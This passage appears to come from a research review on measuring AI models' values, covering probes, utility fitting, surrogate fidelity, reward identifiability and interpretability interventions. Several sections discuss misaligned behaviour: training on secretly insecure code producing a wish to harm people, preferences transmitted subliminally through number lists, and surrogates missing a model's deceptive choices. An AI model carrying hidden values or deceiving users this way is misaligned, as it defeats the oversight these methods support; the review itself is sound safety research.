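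Some of their best evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This broader change did not occur when the user's messages in training asked for insecure code, although the code was essentially the same. The persona selection model attributes the difference to what the code implies about the character writing it. Someone who secretly inserts vulnerabilities is probably malicious, whereas someone who writes insecure code on request is following instructions.

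Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician and repeated their procedure for fitting utilities. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. These results don't show that the network itself holds both Sanders's values and Trump's. The utilities fitted to the default Assistant come from the same procedure, so a good fit can't show that they belong to the network rather than to the Assistant role.

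The website for *Incoherent Values?* cites GLM-4.5 Base, a model without the later training, as further support. Only 10.1% of its sequences rose without a dip, as one might expect from a mixture of many characters. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers scored the base model by its exact probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure. A chat model that always gives the same answer produces ties, which pass. The base model was among the best on a measure of how closely the curves followed a rising trend.

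Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network only simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, it plays the Assistant for its own reasons, and utilities fitted to the Assistant's choices could be accurate but miss the network's own values, which would matter most.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Roles can change what a linear probe measures, even within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with both possible answers and trained a linear classifier to separate true answers from false ones using its activations. Their summary measure is

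margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the classifier's score, q a question, a⁺ its true answer and a⁻ its false one. A negative margin means that the direction now scores false answers above true ones.

In the first experiment, a user told the model that it was "opposite day", followed by two examples of false answers. The model's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin became negative. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. These directions may have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so the researchers trained a new factuality classifier on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

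Even the new direction reversed on some questions in more natural conversations. The researchers replayed a dialogue about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The direction's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, and the margin for those questions turned negative. General facts were almost unaffected, with 95.0% still correct and a positive margin. A conversation about machine consciousness had a similar effect on questions about whether the model has experiences, although the "true" answers to those questions are more open to dispute.

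Several details suggest that the role is responsible. When the model played both sides of an argument about its own consciousness, the scores swung back and forth with each speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have taken part. The changes were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in a 4-billion one, so larger models may be more prone to them.

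The evidence is weaker on ethics than on facts, since it comes only from opposite day, and the researchers tested few conversations. They also read the activations after the answer, so the main experiments don't show that the model used the direction to decide. In a separate test, they steered the model before it answered, along a direction that normally made it more likely to say "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say "no" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, steering worked as usual.

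A probe for values could fail in the same way, and checking it on unrelated material wouldn't reveal the failure. A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation has lost its original meaning, because the truth about chakras doesn't change. But a character's preferences can change, and an evaluative direction should follow them, as Gemma's did when Gilg and colleagues altered its biography.

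### Attaching a role to the claim

The natural reply to the argument from roles is Andrews's suggestion to fit a separate utility function for each role. A researcher can also fix the context, which gives a utility U(x | persona, context) for each option x. The claim "Gemma values debugging above limericks" then becomes "Gemma, as the default Assistant in a short conversation, values debugging above limericks".

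That narrower claim still implies that the Assistant will favour debugging when the wording changes, when the alternative is a task it hasn't seen, and after a long, unrelated conversation. Mazeika and colleagues placed coding records before their questions, which tests the last prediction, and the utilities barely moved. Such predictions are useful even if the network has no values of its own, because the Assistant is the character most users meet.

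The claim does not predict what happens once the role changes. To predict that, a researcher needs a second model of which prompts, conversations or further training bring out which character. The researcher also has to specify the persona and context before the test. Otherwise, every surprising answer could be counted as a new context, and no result could show that the surrogate is wrong.

Four tests would help to distinguish a stable value from one that belongs to a role, and both from an artefact of the question.

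| Test | Stable value | Role-bound value | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the options, reword the question or add "no preference" | Preference remains | Remains within the role | Changes or disappears |
| Improve the preferred option | Still preferred | Still preferred within the role | May lose |
| Collect ratings, choices and free answers | Broad agreement | Agreement within the role | Little agreement |
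| Change the persona, by prompt or by conversation | Preference remains | Changes to suit the character | No pattern that suits the character |

The persona test is not enough alone, because a bias towards the letter "A" could persist across every persona and look like a stable value. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country fails the first test, at least as a measure of how strongly it values them. Gemma's preference for harmless tasks over harmful ones seems to depend at least partly on the role, since the evil persona reversed much of it. A search for stable values could start with any preferences that Gemma's default and evil personas share, then vary the question format for both.

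## Whether a close fit shows that the right objective was found

Even if a model's preferences are the same across wordings, formats and personas, a surrogate that fits them closely could still describe them wrongly. High fidelity means only that two functions agree on average over certain inputs, and quite different objectives can agree in this way.

### When a requirement looks like a trade-off

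Imagine a model that values answers by multiplying two features, accuracy (x) and clarity (y):

value = x·y

An answer with no accuracy is worth nothing to this model, however clear it is. A researcher tests the model on answers in which both features vary independently and evenly between 1 and 2. The best linear fit is

score = 1.5x + 1.5y − 2.25

and its R² is about 0.98. To see why it is so high, write each feature as its average plus a deviation, x = 1.5 + d and y = 1.5 + e. Then

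x·y = 2.25 + 1.5d + 1.5e + d·e

The linear formula captures everything except d·e. Neither deviation can exceed 0.5, so d·e never exceeds 0.25, and it accounts for only 1/55 of the variance.

An answer with x = 0 and y = 3 has a true value of 0, but the surrogate gives it 2.25, the same score as an answer that is average on both measures. The surrogate lets extra clarity make up for missing accuracy, even though the true objective requires accuracy. This error would be more serious if x measured whether the user had consented to an action and y measured how useful the action was.

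A wider test would help less than one might expect. If both features ranged evenly from 0 to 3, the same formula would still be the best linear fit, with an R² of 0.86, which would satisfy many researchers. The largest errors would occur where one feature is nearly absent and the other is plentiful, so a researcher who looked only at the average error would miss the pattern.

### A stand-in for the real feature

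A surrogate can also fit well while using the wrong feature. Suppose a model values a, how much an answer helps the user, but the researcher has measured only b, how much a grader likes it. Both are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. The best linear prediction of a from b is then 0.95b, with an R² of 0.95², or about 0.90. If both features follow bell curves, the surrogate also puts about 90% of pairs of answers in the right order.

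If the correlation reverses to −0.95, perhaps because the grader starts to reward flattery, the same surrogate has

R² = 1 − E[(a − 0.95b)²] = 1 − (1 + 0.9025 + 1.805) ≈ −2.7

The surrogate now does far worse than guessing the average every time and orders only about 10% of pairs correctly, even though the model's values have not changed.

At a correlation of 0.95, the cases in the original data where the two features disagree provide some evidence against feature b. But a researcher who never measured feature a would probably take those cases for noise. CoinRun's training levels lacked even that evidence. A utility model with a separate score for each option, such as those Zhou and Ackerman fitted, can't credit the wrong feature because it uses no features. But it also can't predict anything about options outside its list.

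Engineers who build surrogates for slow computer simulations have the same problem. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) notes that surrogates with equally high accuracy can rely on completely different features.

### Linear models of human judges

Psychologists met these difficulties decades ago when they fitted linear formulas to clinicians' judgements. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) analysed judges who rated people's intelligence or sociability from eight or nine scores. For one judge of intelligence, a weighted sum of the nine scores correlated at 0.948 with the ratings. When the judge rated the same people again several days later, the reliability of the ratings was 0.876. After a correction for this inconsistency, the formula accounted for all the systematic variation in the ratings.

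Hoffman nevertheless denied that a formula like this reveals how a judge thinks, even if it predicts perfectly. If X and Y are positive scores, then X + Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²) always give the same answer by different calculations. Hoffman called a model of a judge *paramorphic* if it matches the judgements but may have a different structure from the process that produced them. The term comes from mineralogy, where calcite that forms from aragonite is called a *paramorph* because both are calcium carbonate but have different crystal structures.

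The two formulas in this example agree on all positive scores, so someone who only wants predictions can use either. The surrogates in the two worked examples above are worse, because they are wrong on inputs the model might well receive.

Hoffman also showed that a fitted weight can be misleading about what a judge used. Suppose one score has a correlation of 0.4 with the judgements, another has none, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.707 with each other. The best weights are 0.8 for the first score and −0.57 for the second. The second weight would be the same even if the judge had never seen that score. The second score improves the fit by cancelling a part of the first score that is unrelated to the judgements.

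One of the judges, a counselling psychologist, said that he looked for patterns. For example, he ignored one pair of scales unless both were very high or very low. Hoffman built a formula from these rules, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman cautioned against drawing much from a single case, so this is weak evidence that the psychologist was wrong about how he made his judgments. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* later reanalysed ratings of mental disorder that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Formulas that took account of how scattered a patient's scores were fitted those ratings better than the linear model did. When a linear formula fits better than one nonlinear formula, the reason may be that the nonlinear formula was badly chosen.

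### Why crude weights do well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) explains why linear formulas often predict well even when their weights are wrong. The table gives correlations with the true outcome for three of the tasks he reviews. The random weights had the right signs but arbitrary sizes.

| Task | Human judges | Linear model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best linear weights |
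|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Predict students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Estimate the value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In the ellipse task, the experimenters gave each shape a value from its size (i), eccentricity (j) and greyness (k), using the formula ij + jk + ik. Every term is a product, so the effect of each feature depends on the other two. A sum of the three features still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true value, as a sum fitted x·y closely in the first worked example.

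Linear formulas do well in such tasks because more of each feature means a higher value, whatever the other features are. Under that condition, sums with quite different weights give similar results. Dawes points out that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the sums rises to 0.93. A close fit is therefore weak evidence about the ratio between two weights. A surrogate that gives honesty twice the weight of helpfulness may fit almost as well as one that does the reverse.

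These results owe much to the features, which people chose. Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing which variables matter but bad at combining them. When a surrogate with hand-picked features fits a language model well, some of its success likewise comes from the researcher's knowledge of what such models tend to value.

A surrogate's accurate predictions don't show that its features are named correctly. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied image classifiers that first score a picture on concepts such as "yellow belly" and then use those scores to name the bird. When they replaced the concepts with random combinations of the network's activations, accuracy remained competitive. Enough random combinations preserve nearly all the information in the activations, so the last stage can still use it to name the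 bird. Similarly, a surrogate could predict well from features labeled "honesty" and "user benefit" even if they don't measure those things.

Randomising the features is a useful check, because fidelity should fall if the features matter. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) found that earlier fidelity measures for concept-based explanations of image models failed this check. Those measures used complicated surrogates that ignored how much importance the explanation gave to each concept. Kumar and Ahuja propose a plain linear surrogate that must use those importances, and score it on every class the model could output, not just the one it picked.

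### Matching the model and matching the data

Eshbaugh compared three models of medical insurance costs. A neural network had an R² of 0.87 on the real costs, and a linear model trained directly on the costs had 0.78. A linear surrogate trained to copy the network had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R² on the real costs was 0.67.

If the network's errors were unrelated to the inputs, the surrogate would have kept 92% of the variation that the network explained, so it should have scored about 0.80 (0.87 × 0.92). It would also have been the best possible linear predictor of the costs, so it should have scored about the same as the model trained on them directly. Its much lower score suggests that it reproduced systematic errors from the network or added some of its own.

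The gap is large enough to call for some caution, though. The surrogate fell short of the directly trained model by 0.11, and the network's entire error was only 0.13. If all the figures came from the same cases and both linear fits were the best available for those cases, most of the network's error would have to follow a linear pattern, which training should have removed. Eshbaugh gives no margins of error for this dataset, so part of the gap may be due to chance or to differences between samples.

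The test on Californian house prices shows that a surrogate's accuracy can change while its fidelity stays the same. Fidelity was about as high in the top tenth of incomes as in the middle of the range. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's in the middle, but 0.086 smaller in the top tenth, where the network did badly.

A surrogate for a learned objective should reproduce the model's mistakes, so poor accuracy on the real target isn't necessarily a fault when the aim is to find out what the model values. In CoinRun, a formula that scores only the coin matches the designers' reward exactly but describes the agent badly. To show what the agent learned, a surrogate has to be fitted to the agent's behaviour rather than to the reward data, which show what training encouraged.

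*Man vs Model of Man* found that linear models of clinicians generally made better diagnoses than the clinicians themselves. Dawes discusses one explanation, that a formula keeps a judge's general policy and drops the inconsistency. But random weights did about as well as weights derived from the judges, so the formulas' success doesn't show that they captured anything specific to those judges.

Eshbaugh's result still matters for values because the small part of a network's output that a surrogate misses can contain everything that sets the network apart from a simpler model. The surrogate missed 8% of the variation in the network's output, and the network's advantage over the directly trained linear model was 0.09. Similarly, a surrogate that reproduces 98% of a model's choices might miss the 2% in which the model deceives its user, and those might matter most.

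### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, gave an early demonstration that a simplified model can match the original on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. They trained small language models to predict each closing bracket in strings such as "[()]", with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. The second attention layer in these models determines how much each earlier symbol contributes to a prediction. They simplified this layer by compressing its internal vectors to a few dimensions.

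With only four dimensions, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Anyone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

A different simplification instead overestimated how well the model would generalise. Friedman and colleagues made the layer put all its attention on the single highest-scoring symbol. This version matched the original well, even on new patterns, until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On the more deeply nested brackets, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version was right slightly more often.

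The compressed vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions. The coarse information was enough for familiar strings.

The researchers found a similar gap in somewhat larger models trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. When the researchers simplified a component that helps copy words from earlier in the code, agreement on repeated words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, so not every change of input exposes a bad simplification. These were all small models, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time.

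Later research found related problems with *circuits*, small subnetworks that researchers extract from a model to explain one of its behaviours. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the usual methods find circuits that fail on unfamiliar data, and proposes a way to select components with stability guarantees. According to *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), most of the circuits it tested preserve the model's correct answers but don't account for its errors. A value surrogate with the same weakness would explain a model's good behaviour but not its misconduct.

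The score can also mislead a search. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows that a standard fidelity measure sometimes gives a higher score to the circuit that performs worse on new data. Geiger and colleagues write that the risk of overfitting grows as search tools become more powerful. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the field's open problems.

One response is to require more than agreement on a sample. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes surrogates that match a model on a finite set of inputs from those that reproduce it exactly over all inputs or a defined region of them. An exact match would rule out both worked examples within the region it covers, but surrogates that match on a finite set are much more common.

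### What behaviour leaves undetermined

In principle, more testing can expose all of the errors described so far. But some ambiguity would remain even if a researcher could watch a model indefinitely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out, for each of several kinds of data, which reward functions remain indistinguishable even when the data are unlimited.

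The simplest ambiguity is the arbitrary scale that fitted utilities also have. It does no harm, because the order of preference stays the same.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. It changes a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The discount factor γ sets how much less later rewards count, and Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for delivering a parcel to a desk and loses a little for every step it takes. Now add a point for each metre it moves towards the desk and subtract one for each metre it moves away. With no discounting, every route to the desk earns the same total bonus, equal to the starting distance. The best route is therefore the same as before. The first reward suggests a robot that wants to deliver parcels, and the second suggests one that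 also likes approaching desks, but watching an ideal robot make its deliveries could never tell us which reward it had.

Two different rewards may also be indistinguishable until the environment changes. If an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability, a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails has the same average as a reward of 1 for either, so an agent that maximises its average reward would make the same choices under both. If heads became 90% likely, the first reward would average 1.8 and the second would still average 1, so the agent's choices might differ. A surrogate based on the wrong reward could therefore fit perfectly at the original odds and still mispredict the agent's choices at the new ones.

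Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a deeper problem. An agent's behaviour depends on its reward R and on its *planner* p, the process that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

π = p(R)

Suppose a model always picks debugging over limericks. At least three pairs of reward and planner would lead to this choice:

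- The model values debugging and picks the best option.
- The model values limericks and picks the worst option.
- The model values neither and picks debugging by rote.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and absurd pairs like the ones above add very little to that. An explanation that separates an agent's real goals from its mistakes is more complex because it needs more information. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little extra code, so the exact opposite of the true values is almost as simple as the true values. Simplicity here means the length of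 the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, and they assume a reasonable one.

They conclude that observers need assumptions about how rational the agent is, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. Utility models assume that a model picks the best option, with some random noise. The same problem arises on a small scale in the dispute over whether GPT-4o's habit of answering "A" even when the options are swapped reflects indifference or bias.

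The theorem concerns only what an observer can learn from behaviour. Activations and training records may provide evidence for one explanation over another, but someone would still have to decide which internal processes count as mistakes.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Since very different numbers can express the same objective, comparing a surrogate's raw scores with a known reward would be misleading. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) sets out a distance called EPIC that allows for this. It first converts each reward into a standard form that removes any potential shaping. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of states and actions, and turns it into a distance:

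D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only in scale, a constant or shaping, and 1 if they are exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that calculating this distance exactly requires every possible transition between states, which is practical only in small environments.

EPIC distance still depends on the test distribution. If we treat each choice in the worked examples as a single step, so that shaping plays no part, the distance between x·y and its linear fit is only 0.07 on the original range. The distance between the features a and b is 0.16 when their correlation is 0.95, and 0.99 when it is −0.95.

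*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is *sound*. A distance is sound if, when two rewards are very close, an agent optimising one is guaranteed to lose little under the other, relative to the gap between the best and worst it could do. Roughly, the guarantee fails because two rewards can share a large part that has no effect in a given environment, like the redistribution between heads and tails, but be opposites in the small part that does. So even if a reconstruction of a language model's reward is close to the original by this measure, we can't be sure that the two would lead to similar behaviour.

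### Copying a whole network

A researcher could avoid choosing features by training a second network to imitate the first, but the imitation is often poor even when both have the same architecture. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits, then trained a student with the same architecture to imitate it. Given enough images, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test cases. With a larger network and a harder set of images, agreement stayed far below that level, even after the researchers added many artificial images.

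The student had the capacity to match its teacher perfectly, so its size did not cause the mismatch. The researchers found similar results with another architecture, a larger image collection and film reviews. They identify the training procedure as a key cause, because it often failed to make the student match the teacher even on the data used for distillation.

A student can also be more accurate than its teacher, but only if it fails to copy the teacher exactly. In one experiment with identical networks, adding data brought the student closer to the teacher but made it less accurate. Results for language models are also mixed. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak relation between how well a student performed and how closely it matched its teacher. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), where students were trained on small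 datasets, closer agreement with the teacher was associated with larger gains from distillation, but no student matched its teacher completely.

Stanton and colleagues also explain why raw agreement can mislead. Two independently trained networks that are 75% and 95% accurate must agree on at least 70% of cases, because both are right at least that often. They therefore compare each student with another student distilled from a different teacher. The same control would suit value surrogates. If utilities fitted to one company's model predict another company's model just as well, the fit shows what the two models have in common but little that is specific to either.

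### Preferences that pass through numbers

Distillation can also transfer more than anyone can see in the data. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a student acquires a preference from text that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats.
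2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
4. They train a student on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives evidence that the signal depends on details of the teacher's weights rather than any hidden meaning in the numbers. When the researchers added the same kind of random noise to the weights of teacher and student, transfer increased by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

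This is a problem for any claim that rests on fidelity. A person who compared the student's number lists with the teacher's would see nothing about cats, however closely the lists matched. A linear surrogate with readable features, such as the size of the numbers, would have no feature for the preference for cats. Both checks could find a close fit on number lists without revealing what the student says about animals.

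The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. The *rank* of the addition limits how many independent directions it can change. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated all of the model's weights.

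The rate also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. At rank 32, it fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt that the student had seen in training. So a preference can be strong in one context and nearly absent in another that is almost identical, and a surrogate fitted in either would be wrong about the other. Nief and colleagues call the effect a LoRA artefact, but Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's training service, whose methods OpenAI doesn't disclose.

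A single direction carries much of the preference. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect at ranks below 64 by keeping only the strongest component of the learned addition. This fits the title of *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). But a direction linked to a topic need not show whether the model likes that topic. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as more similar to the teacher's favourite thing, such as an owl or the colour crimson. In a further test with owls and crimson, the shift was about as large when the teacher hated the thing as when it loved it. The students' answers did reflect the difference. They named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

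## Whether probes and interventions show what the network uses by itself

The experiments with owls and crimson show that finding a direction linked to a topic tells us little about what a model prefers. To support a claim about values, we need evidence that the network uses the direction to choose when nobody interferes. A probe shows only that the information is present. Steering and swapping activations show that changing the information can change the choice, but the network may normally choose in another way.

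### What a probe's accuracy is worth

A probe can succeed because of what it has learned itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "table" might count as an adverb in every sentence, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. Grammar doesn't help with this *control task*, so the probe has to memorise a tag for each word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

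selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes would have seemed equally informative if judged only on the real tags.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

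Low selectivity can come from the activations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe on the same control task, and it got 74.48% of the random tags right. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the paper, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Activations can contain a lot of it, because the labels depend on the word and the activations identify the word.

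A good control randomises the labels but keeps any structure that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a state copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat their shuffled counterparts.

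For a preference probe, the equivalent structure is topic. If a model prefers code to verse, a probe could do well by memorising one value per topic. Shuffling the utilities among tasks on the same topic would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from topic alone. Gilg and colleagues addressed the same problem by testing on unseen topics, where values memorised for the training topics don't help.

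Content-only baselines, such as the text encoder that Gilg and colleagues used, test a different possibility, that the text alone would predict the preferences equally well. Even a crude measure like the length of each option can serve as a baseline.

### A probe for human preference

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much these checks matter. Kirin studied Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a language model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each piece of text. The data were pairs of replies to the same conversation, each labeled with the reply a person had preferred. A linear probe on the model's activations picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 held-out pairs. Choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, and a formula based on length and the size of the activations was right 52.9% of the time. The activations therefore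 contain information about human preference beyond length, but the probe recovered it only weakly.

An earlier version of the paper reported 84.5% for the linear probe and 95.2% for a more complex evaluator. Kirin withdrew both figures. The evaluator's test had always put the preferred reply first. When Kirin reran the test, the evaluator scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped, because in about three-quarters of pairs it favoured whichever reply came first. Averaging its scores over both orders lowered its accuracy to 64.7%.

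The linear probe's score had a different fault. Each pair of replies supplied two examples: the difference between their activations, and that same difference with its sign reversed. A random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set, so a probe that had fitted the first automatically got the second right.

Even an accurate linear probe could not have settled what Kirin most wanted to know, which was whether the model represents preference as a property of each reply or only as a comparison between them. If h_A and h_B are the activations for the two replies, then

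w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

A linear probe trained on the comparison thus also scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other, so it would look the same whether the model had evaluated the replies separately or together. Kirin therefore trained two small nonlinear networks. The one that read both replies together got 65.6%, and the one that scored them separately got 64.9%. The 95% interval for the gap ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so Kirin counts the difference as unresolved.

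Utility models assume that each option has a separate score. A linear probe builds in the same assumption, so the probe's success can't confirm it. Gilg and colleagues avoid part of the problem by applying their probe to prompts that contain only one task.

Kirin's labels also record what people preferred. A model could represent human taste very accurately, perhaps because doing so helps it predict text, and still base its choices on something else. Testing whether the model uses that representation to choose requires changing the activations.

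### Removing a direction and adding it

Erasing information from a network's activations is the most direct test of whether the network uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how its word predictions changed. High probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used it to predict words.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite an example closer to values. In one pretrained model, a linear probe could detect the moral framing of a question, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. The direction that encoded the framing was almost at right angles to the direction that determined the verdict, so moving along one barely changed the position along the other.

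A direction is *sufficient* to change a choice if adding it changes the choice, and *necessary* for the choice if removing it does so. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a network adds up two internal signals, each of which adds 1 point to debugging's lead over a limerick, for a total lead of 2. Removing one signal leaves a lead of 1, so the network still picks debugging. Lowering that signal by 3 instead makes the lead −1, so the network picks the limerick. The signal is therefore sufficient but not necessary, even though the network uses it every time. Gemma's preference direction is similar, since steering along it changes nearly every choice and removing it changes almost none.

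The example also shows that a failed erasure doesn't prove the network ignores a direction. An erasure may also fail because some models have backup components that become active only when another part stops working, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) mention in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Even if erasing a direction changes the model's choices, the direction may have nothing to do with preference, because the erasure may have stopped the model from understanding the options. The researcher should check that the model can still describe and do the tasks.

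Whether an edit changes the model's choice also depends on how close the choice was. *When Every Choice Is Correct* reports an edit to a single neuron in Qwen3-4B, which was asked to name a number from 1 to 30. Across eighteen versions of the prompt, the edit always lowered the log odds of 17 against 15, by 0.284 on average. But it changed the model's top answer in only one version, where 17 had led by 0.39. The median gap between the two numbers was about 19.8. Counting changed answers would suggest that the edit almost never works, and reporting only the one changed answer would exaggerate its strength.

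In the same prompt, the edit raised the odds of 17 against 23 but lowered the probability of 17 from 0.60 to 0.49, because 15 gained more. A two-option test can therefore show that an edit favours one option over the other without showing that the model would pick that option from a longer list.

### A patch that works by another route

Makelov and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different error, in which an intervention succeeds through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate it with a network of three hidden neurons that simply copies its input x to its output:

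h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third passes information about the input to the output.

If we run the network on x = 1 but replace the third neuron's activation with its value from a run on x = 5, the activations become (1, 0, 5) and the output becomes 5, as it should.

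Next, leave the third neuron alone and swap along the direction halfway between the first two, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is (2, 2, 0). The new state is

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

This swap is as successful as the correct one, judged by the output. It works because the first neuron differs between the runs, and the swap carries half of that difference to the second neuron, which is normally silent. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the network stores x in the first two neurons.

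Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, where the model has to name whichever person is mentioned only once. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, both in a block of neurons called an MLP and in the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one. At 100% the lead is gone, and above 100% the wrong name is ahead on average.

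| What the researchers swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later components can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but swapping the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that nothing downstream can read, like the first neuron in the small example. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely, partly because they found such directions even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

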